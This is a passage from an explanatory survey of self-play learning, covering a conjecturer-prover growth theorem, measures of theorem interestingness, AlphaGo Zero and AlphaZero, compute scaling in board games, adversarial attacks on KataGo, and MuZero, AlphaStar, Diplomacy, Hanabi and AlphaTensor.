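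The main result also assumes that the system starts with proofs of some theorems and can compute the neighbours of any theorem. The last assumption about the prover is that if the system has proofs for a collection of theorems, training on a large enough sample produces a prover that reaches success rate p on all but a small fraction ε of the collection.

In each round, the conjecturer picks a proved theorem and moves to a random neighbour. With p at 50%, the prover has at least a 25% chance of proving the neighbour at each attempt, so 20 attempts will include a valid proof more than 99% of the time. The verifier identifies the valid proof, and the new theorem joins the next training collection. Training then brings the success rate on that collection back up to 50%, and the conjecturer can take another step.

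How fast the number of theorems grows depends on the shape of the graph. The connectivity condition, known as the strong isoperimetric inequality, requires every finite set of theorems to have plenty of edges leading out of it. If the conjecturer chooses all neighbours with equal probability, there must be a number κ such that, for every finite set A,

deg(A) ≤ κ × (the number of edges that leave A),

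where deg(A) counts the edges at each theorem in A and adds up the totals. The table compares three infinite graphs by looking at all the theorems within ten steps of a starting point.

| Shape of the graph | Theorems within 10 steps | Edges leaving the set ÷ deg(A) | Connectivity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 2 neighbours each | 21 | 4.8% | fails |
| Square grid, 4 neighbours each | 221 | 9.5% | fails |
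| Branching tree, 3 neighbours each | 3,070 | 33.4% | holds with κ = 3 |

On the line and the grid, the percentage falls towards zero as the set grows. On the tree it always stays above a third. When the condition holds and ε is less than 1/(2κ²), Chen and Li's theorem guarantees that the number of theorems the prover can prove is at least some starting amount multiplied in every round by

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

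With κ = 3 and ε = 1%, this factor is about 1.10, so the guaranteed number doubles roughly every seven rounds. This number includes theorems that the prover could prove but that never came up in training.

### What the connectivity condition leaves out

Real mathematics may well contain hard regions with few routes in. A beginner might reach a million theorems in small steps and then need one difficult idea to get further. The connectivity condition rules this out by assumption. If each of the million theorems has three neighbours and κ is 3, at least a million edges must lead out of the set.

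Even when the condition holds, the growth may not produce useful theorems. For example, a graph satisfies the condition if it consists of two infinite branching trees, one of easy theorems and one of hard theorems, connected by a single edge. A conjecturer that starts deep in the easy tree and moves at random will probably never find that edge, but the number of proved theorems will still grow exponentially.

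Chen and Li also require the graph to be connected, so that a chain of small steps leads from the starting theorems to every other theorem on it. The chain may be extremely long. In cryptography, the ring of powers in their example can have around 2^256 members, and a prover moving round it one step at a time would never reach most of them. (The ring is finite, so it fails the connectivity condition anyway.) If the graph includes every theorem, Church's result implies that no computable formula gives an upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach a theorem of a given length. With such a formula, a program could explore the graph up to the limit and decide whether a statement was provable by checking whether it had appeared.

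The assumption about training must also fail eventually for any particular neural network. A network that reads and writes texts of limited length can prove only finitely many theorems, so exponential growth must stop unless someone enlarges the network. Chen and Li do not measure whether real theorems form a graph of the required shape. They also acknowledge that the conjecturer does not adapt to what is difficult for the current prover and cannot combine two theorems, for instance by using "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z".

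### Many theorems, one idea

A set of theorems can grow exponentially while containing hardly any mathematics. Suppose a prover that can prove 17 + 25 = 42 does about as well when both numbers have one more digit. The theorem then has 100 longer neighbours, from 170 + 250 = 420 to 179 + 259 = 438. Each of those has another 100, so there are 10,000 new sums two steps from the start and a million three steps away. They form a branching tree that satisfies the connectivity condition. Every sum is a different statement with a valid proof, but they can all be solved by the column addition taught in primary school.

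Chen and Li recognise this problem and mention increasingly complex arithmetic as an example. They suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a small number of steps, τ, of something the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems are all about sums and the other's are split between sums and geometry, the second prover will usually have more new theorems within a step or two.

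To increase this number, Chen and Li define a measure of diversity for the training collection. Pick a theorem from the collection at random, then take τ random steps along the edges of the graph. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there. The diversity is

1 / (the sum over all x of q(x)² / π(x)).

Suppose the graph has 100 theorems and a long walk visits them all equally often. The diversity is 1 if the τ steps are equally likely to end at any theorem, 0.5 if they are equally likely to end at any of only 50 theorems, and 0.01 if they always end at the same one. High diversity guarantees that many theorems lie within τ steps of the prover's knowledge. For example, a diversity of 0.5 and an ε of 1% guarantee at least 49 such theorems.

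Chen and Li then design a conjecturer that chooses its moves to increase diversity. They analyse it on a graph of theorems grouped into clusters. Each theorem is a neighbour of every other theorem in its cluster and of one theorem in each of several other clusters. If each cluster has 1,000 theorems and links to four others, a conjecturer that moves at random leaves its cluster about once in 250 steps, while theirs leaves on about four steps out of five.

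This would help a conjecturer stuck on sums reach geometry if the two were linked. But the measure treats all clusters as equally valuable, so a system could score well by moving between long sums, long products and lists of digits to sort, without ever reaching a theorem that anyone cares about.

### What is a theorem worth?

Several researchers have tried to define a theorem's worth by compression, meaning how much it shortens the rest of mathematics. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) weigh the length of a collection of theorems against its ability to prove new theorems in a few steps. A list of 10,000 sums does badly because it is long and proves little else, while the general rule for addition is short and proves all of them. Joining the sums with "and" into one theorem doesn't help, since the result is as long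 as the list.

Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value is the part that definitions and lemmas can compress. They analysed Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where each new result can refer to earlier ones by name. A typical entry has between 50 and 120 words and symbols, however many layers of earlier results lie beneath it. If every reference were written out in full, an entry's length would roughly double with each layer, and the longest entry would have about 10^104 symbols. Most of formal mathematics probably can't be shortened like this. For example, mathematicians believe that when a typical large logical puzzle has no solution, any proof of this is exponentially long and essentially checks every possibility.

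One of their measures divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, after definitions have shortened the text. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very highly, because it takes one line to state and an enormous amount of mathematics to prove. But a conjecturer could cheat with the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 is shorter than 10^100 symbols, which would score far higher. Replacing 10^100 with other huge numbers gives an endless supply of similar statements. Aksenov and colleagues propose to correct for this with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a theorem would also gain credit when other high-scoring theorems depended on it.

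Another proposal makes a theorem's worth depend on what the learner already knows. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defines the interest of something new as the further compression a learner can expect to achieve by studying it. Random digits have no interest in this sense because they contain no pattern. A table of sums would be interesting to a prover only while it was still learning to add.

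*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested several such measures against mathematicians' choices. One test used the 3,205 theorems that Mathlib's contributors had marked as main results. In pairs of one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same field, the ratio of proof length to statement length ranked the marked one higher 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted combination of features, including the depth of the chain of results behind the proof, did so 78.3% of the time. Adding a language model's judgment raised this to 81.3%. These features are available as soon as someone has proved the theorem. Adding how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the predictions.

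The features were much less useful for telling a good theorem from a slightly different one. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of them, for example by weakening them or restricting them to special cases. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice. Most of this small advantage disappeared on kinds of variant missing from the training data. A conjecturer that alters known theorems has to make this distinction constantly, which may be one reason conjecturers in experiments drift into useless statements.

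## Experiments: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's two best-known self-play experiments produced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a more general version that followed within two months, learned chess, shogi and Go the same way.

### The algorithm step by step

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), write AlphaGo Zero's neural network as

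(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here s is the current position and the seven before it, and θ is the network's parameters. The output p assigns a probability to each move, and v predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs 1,600 simulations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. For each move it keeps the network's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average forecast Q for the positions that the search has reached through that move. One simulation has three steps:

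1. From the position on the board, follow the move with the highest Q + U. Do the same from the next position, and so on, until the line reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Run the network on that position to get its p and v.
3. Go back along the line, adding 1 to N for every move on it and including v in each move's average. A position that is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

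The bonus U is

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N),

where c is a constant that people choose. U is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search relies more and more on Q.

After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move may be tried.

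When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Every position in the game becomes a training example consisting of s, π and z. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − (the sum over all moves of π × log p) + c′‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss function penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's weights small, which discourages it from memorising particular games.

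In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, and training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating games.

### One position, with invented numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Let c be 1, and suppose every simulation through A returns a forecast of 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5 and every one through C returns −0.4. The network gives A the highest probability, although B leads to better positions.

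If the search breaks the initial tie in favour of the most probable move, its first three simulations all go through A. The table shows the numbers just before the fourth.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The fourth simulation tries B and gets 0.5. B's average is now much higher than A's, so the search keeps returning to it. After 16 simulations it has visited A 4 times, B 11 times and C once, which makes the search probabilities 25%, 69% and 6%.

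Suppose the network had forecast 0.20 for the position, and the program plays B and wins, so z is 1. Without its third term, the loss is 0.64 for the forecast plus 1.20 for the move probabilities, or 1.84. An adjustment that raised the forecast to 0.25 and changed the move probabilities to 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 would reduce the loss to 1.64. The next search from this position would then try B on its third simulation instead of its fourth.

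### Why the next player is usually stronger

The search can find a better move than the network suggests because it evaluates the positions that follow. In the example, the network underrated B but gave favourable forecasts for the positions after it, and the search combined these judgements. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the exact score from the rules instead of an estimate.

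Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. In a tournament among Go programs, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, while its network playing without search had 3,055. Training narrows this gap, and the next search can then use its 1,600 simulations on more promising lines.

Improvement is not guaranteed, because the network only approximates the search's move probabilities, and a change that helps in one position can hurt in another. The 55% test guards against versions that are plainly worse, but it would not detect a cycle in which each version beats the one before it yet loses to an older one. AlphaZero dropped the test and still improved.

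### The results

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days, and its second, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40. Its opponents were earlier DeepMind programs, including AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) then reported AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, the champion chess program, and Elmo, the champion shogi program. Each match in the table had 100 games.

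| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
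| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero's training times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. In matches, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero each ran on a single machine with four of these chips.

The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in 2018 with longer and more varied tests. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and, after a new 13-day training run in Go, 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It also beat both a newer Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it beat the original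 Stockfish with a tenth as much thinking time as its opponent. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000.

DeepMind also tested whether training on human games would have worked better. It trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. This network predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught player beat the one trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training, and ended up better at predicting the winners of professional games.

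That experiment shows that self-play beats imitation, but not that starting from human games is harmful. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then trained by self-play with the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and reached a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher, but the lack of human data may not be the only reason, since Master also used hand-designed features.

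### Where the curves flatten

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the repeated collapses seen in some earlier self-play systems. After 3 hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. This speed was soon cited as evidence in a debate between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about sudden jumps in AI ability. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a simple chasing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

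Both programs' ratings rise steeply early in training and then flatten. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The fully trained program's score against Stockfish, 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses, corresponds to a lead of only about 52 rating points, so the remaining 400,000 steps seem to have added little. Frequent draws may hide some of the improvement in chess, but the curve for Go flattens too.

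The three-day AlphaGo Zero had stopped improving before reaching the highest possible level of play, since AlphaZero later won 61% of their games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) suggests that DeepMind's networks were too small for the amount of training. If the pattern it found in simpler games carried over, networks up to 100 times as large would have played better with the same amount of compute.

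### How strength grows with computing power

To measure how close self-play gets to perfect play, researchers need a game for which perfect play is known. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero algorithm on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training, and rated them in about 700 million games.

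On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computing power followed the same S-shaped curve from random play to perfect play. In the middle of the curve, ten times the computing power added about 500 rating points, and a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

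The best 9 by 9 player took just under three hours to train on one graphics card. If the factor of seven held up to 19 by 19, the width of a Go board, reaching perfect play at Hex would take about 280 million times as long, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. This extrapolates far from seven small boards, but it illustrates how a fixed algorithm can work perfectly on one board and be impractically slow on a bigger one.

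Programs can also use computing power to search during a game. In Jones's experiments, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

Neumann and Gros did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They used a different scale for playing strength, γ, on which a player's expected score against an opponent is

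γ / (γ + γ of the opponent).

A rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so adding 400 points multiplies γ by ten. In both games, γ grew in proportion to about N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters in the network, and to C^0.55, where C is the computing power used by networks of the best size. Doubling C therefore multiplied γ by about 1.46, which gave an expected score of 59% against the original player. Both patterns held until play was nearly perfect.

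Whether these gains look like diminishing or increasing returns depends on the scale. On the rating scale, each gain of the same size requires several times as much computing power as the last. In terms of γ, the same Hex results give an exponent of about 1.3, so doubling the computing power more than doubles γ.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses these studies as examples of strength that grows as a power of compute, and suggests that performance may be unbounded in some games whose best strategies are unknown. For a board of fixed size, at most the scale used to measure performance can be unbounded. Go has a performance ceiling even if nobody has found it, and in all three games where researchers could see the ceiling, strength stopped increasing there.

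More computing power does not always help. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. In both games the board empties as play goes on, so a small set of nearly empty positions comes up often. The largest Oware networks became better at these easy positions and forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter far more. Perfect play does not explain the decline, since Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

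The same study found that networks generally learn positions in order of how often they occur in self-play. In Connect Four, the networks' forecasts were less accurate for rare positions, even though those positions were easier for an ordinary search program.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed, and each attacker used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attackers started from scratch, so they first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as they began to win.

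Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. This attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

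Neither attacker is good at Go, and human amateurs beat both. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's rating fairly summarized its results against ordinary opponents but was a poor guide to its worst-case performance. A perfect Go player that alternated colours would win at least half its games against anyone, so KataGo's losses to these attackers show that it was far from perfect play.

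Self-play probably missed the trick because both players had the same weakness. A copy of KataGo that fails to detect the danger to its own ring will also fail to detect the chance to capture its opponent's. The mistake goes unpunished, so training on the games does not correct it. As both copies improve, they play towards positions they evaluate highly, and these may hardly ever include a surrounded ring. Schaul's coverage condition then fails, because the training games leave out situations that an unbeatable program would have to handle. More search helps only partly, since it relies on the same network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions.

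KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attackers kept winning, which suggests that missing positions were not the whole problem. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% against the May version, even when KataGo searched 16 times as much. These win rates are lower than the original ones, so the extra training made attacks harder. But humans easily handle all these shapes once they know the idea, while KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

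### What people supplied

In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is true of knowledge about Go, but people still set the rules, the search method, the network's design and the learning algorithm, and all four stayed fixed during training.

The search used the rules to work out the result of each move (a later program, MuZero, learned its own substitute for the rules). Because Go is symmetric under rotation and reflection, AlphaGo Zero could also turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not do this because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. It used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for all three games.

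Skill did not carry over from one game to another. AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each of its three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The general part of AlphaZero was its learning procedure, which self-play did not change.

The one small exception was that the results of self-play fed back into the procedure between runs, but only to set a few constants. An optimisation program chose some of AlphaGo Zero's search settings by testing how well an already trained network played with them. DeepMind repeated this before the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run.

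The larger improvements to the procedure came from researchers. When DeepMind trained different network designs on the same games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with a newer one from image recognition added over 600 rating points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and predict the winner added about another 600. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, and its redesigned successor overtook it in a day and a half. KataGo's developer then found changes which Wang and colleagues say made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in an earlier superhuman program of the same type.

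## Experiments: games that lack one of the features of Go

Go suits self-play unusually well. It gives a learning program six advantages:

1. A computer can work out the position after any move exactly and almost instantly, so the program has a perfect and cheap simulator.
2. Both players see the whole board.
3. There are only two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss.
4. A player never has more than 362 moves to choose from, and the list stays the same from game to game.
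5. Every game ends.
6. The final position always settles who won.

Researchers have also trained programs on games that lack one or more of these advantages. The results help show which advantages self-play requires and which only make it easier, although few of the games differ from Go in just one respect.

### MuZero: a search that does not use the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move it considers, list the legal moves there, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaces the rules in all three roles with a model it learns.

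One part of MuZero's network turns the recent positions into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a move, and produces the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result, as AlphaZero's network does with a real position. The search therefore goes from one hidden state to the next without constructing a board.

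To train the network, the algorithm takes a position from a finished game along with the next five moves. It runs the network through those moves and adjusts the weights so that the outputs at each step match the search's move probabilities and the game's result. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board as long as the predictions are accurate. The search can consider illegal moves a few turns ahead, but the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in real games.

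MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model still worked well in Go when the search had ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

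MuZero does without the rules only in its search, although people sometimes describe it as learning without them. A separate program still applied the real rules to every move MuZero played, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and reported the result. MuZero also needed a lot of this real experience, using 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play.

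### AlphaStar: hidden information and a vast choice of actions

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, and they act in real time, choosing from about 10^26 possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) reached the top human league, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

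A program that starts with random actions may never discover good strategies in this game. Suppose it has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but building them and using them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of actions. The program's first clumsy attempts with aircraft will lose, so training will make it less likely to try them again.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human players from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained by playing, but the human games continued to guide it. The training algorithm penalised it for departing from the imitation network's choices, and sometimes rewarded it for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had.

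StarCraft also has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so DeepMind trained a league of agents that included frozen copies of earlier versions. The main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and at least half on past versions from the whole league, playing more often against the versions they beat least often. If an agent beat an old version with probability x, it met that version with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^k, where k is a constant. Suppose k is 2 and there are three old versions, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The agent will play 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them, respectively.

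The league also contained exploiters, which did not have to be good all-round players. Some trained only to beat the main agents, much like the attackers that beat KataGo, and others looked for strategies that no agent in the league could defeat. The main agents then played against the exploiters and learned to counter them. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

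DeepMind tested the ingredients separately in smaller runs on a single map. With no human data, the agent reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936. Further training by play raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from human choices raised it to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824.

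A rating can be misleading in a game with cycles. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But against its hardest past version, the self-play agent won only 46% of games, while the agent trained on the mixture won about 70%.

The run without human data was short, so it does not prove that self-play from scratch can't learn StarCraft. It also doesn't show which difference from Go caused the trouble, because StarCraft combines hidden information with a huge choice of actions and very long games. DeepMind also gave the part of the network that forecast the winner information about both players' units during training, which removed some of the hidden information. Agents trained this way won 82% of their test games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose forecasts used only their own view.

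### Diplomacy: seven players who need one another

The board game Diplomacy separates two of these difficulties, because it has a popular two-player version with the same rules as the full game. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. The players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. An order can move a unit or support another unit's move, even a rival's. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. Researchers mostly use no-press Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

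Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA can't examine every combination of orders, so its network proposes some promising ones and the program makes small changes to them to look for better ones. In the two-player version, DORA averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Self-play can therefore reach a superhuman level from scratch even when the number of possible actions is enormous. Like KataGo, DORA could still be beaten, and a program trained specifically against it won about 90% of their games.

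The same method produced a much less useful agent for the seven-player game. Equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. When one copy of DORA played six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, DORA scored 11%. When one SearchBot played six copies of DORA, SearchBot scored only 1.1%. DORA did even worse against six copies of a DORA from a separate training run, scoring 7.5% or 3.2% depending on which run supplied the single player.

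These results make sense because an attack in Diplomacy often needs support from a second player, whose support order must match the attack exactly. Suppose France and Germany could attack either of two provinces together. The attack works if they choose the same province and fails otherwise. Copies of one agent always make matching choices, so self-play does not favor the plan that people would expect. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but in Diplomacy it is safe only if the other players play the same equilibrium.

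Starting from human games is not enough to fix this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that such agents drifted away from human play as self-play continued. Their new agent, Diplodocus, kept a permanent link to human play by maximising

expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where π is the agent's probabilities for different orders, τ is the probabilities of a network that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. If the agent's estimate of an order's score is Q, the best compromise is to choose that order with a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ). Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B's expected score is 0.02 higher. The agent will choose B about 12% of the time if λ is 0.1, 45% if λ is 0.01, and almost always if λ is 0.001.

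During training, Diplodocus modeled some of the other players as following human habits closely (large λ) and others as mostly pursuing points (small λ). It chose its own orders with a small λ. The aim was to play well among people without copying their mistakes.

The researchers tested it in a tournament of 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, and DORA came 32nd. Diplodocus averaged 26–27% and DORA 13%. Each agent played 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but it plainly did better than DORA.

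### Hanabi: cooperation with a stranger

The card game Hanabi has no opposing sides. The players share a score of up to 25, which they earn by playing the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and relies on a limited number of hints from the others about colours and numbers. Teams do well by giving the hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

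In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, because they are worth more, but separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each choose at random among the nine will score about 0.11 points on average, so they should both pull the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

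To find strategies of this kind, Hu and colleagues shuffled the names of the colours separately for each partner during training, so that no colour could acquire a private meaning. Their best agents scored 22.07 with agents from separate runs. With 20 human partners, an agent trained this way averaged 15.75 points, and one trained by ordinary self-play averaged 9.15. The method was less successful with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained this way scored 17.36 with agents from separate runs and 12.18 with a bot that imitated people.

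By November 2026, agents from separate runs could cooperate almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi, but human conventions were still difficult for them. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tried agents with four kinds of partner:

| Agent | A copy of itself | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows a human rulebook |
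|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards varied choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a program written by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Rewarding varied choices made agents from separate runs compatible with one another but hardly helped with the human rulebook. For the last two rows, a language model read a description of the human conventions and spent up to two hours writing a Hanabi-playing program and testing it against itself. In the last row, a neural network then trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from that program's moves. As in Diplomacy, the agent became skilful through self-play, but people determined which of many workable conventions it learned.

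Lean checks a proof the same way whatever the prover's habits are, so a prover doesn't need a partner familiar with those habits. But a conjecturer and prover that train only with each other could become very good at a kind of mathematics that is of no use to anyone else.

### AlphaTensor: a mathematical problem turned into a game

AlphaTensor approaches the question from the other direction, by giving a mathematical problem most of the features of Go. The problem is to multiply two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. If the first matrix has entries a₁, a₂ in its top row and a₃, a₄ below, and the others use the same numbering, the usual method needs eight:

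c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications. It also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a one-player game. For 2 by 2 matrices, the board is a 4 by 4 by 4 block of numbers. The number in place (i, j, k) is 1 if aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ and 0 otherwise, so the block starts with eight 1s. A move consists of three lists, u, v and w, each with four whole numbers from a small range such as −2 to 2. The program then subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from the number in each place (i, j, k). The player tries to reduce the block to zeros in as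 few moves as possible.

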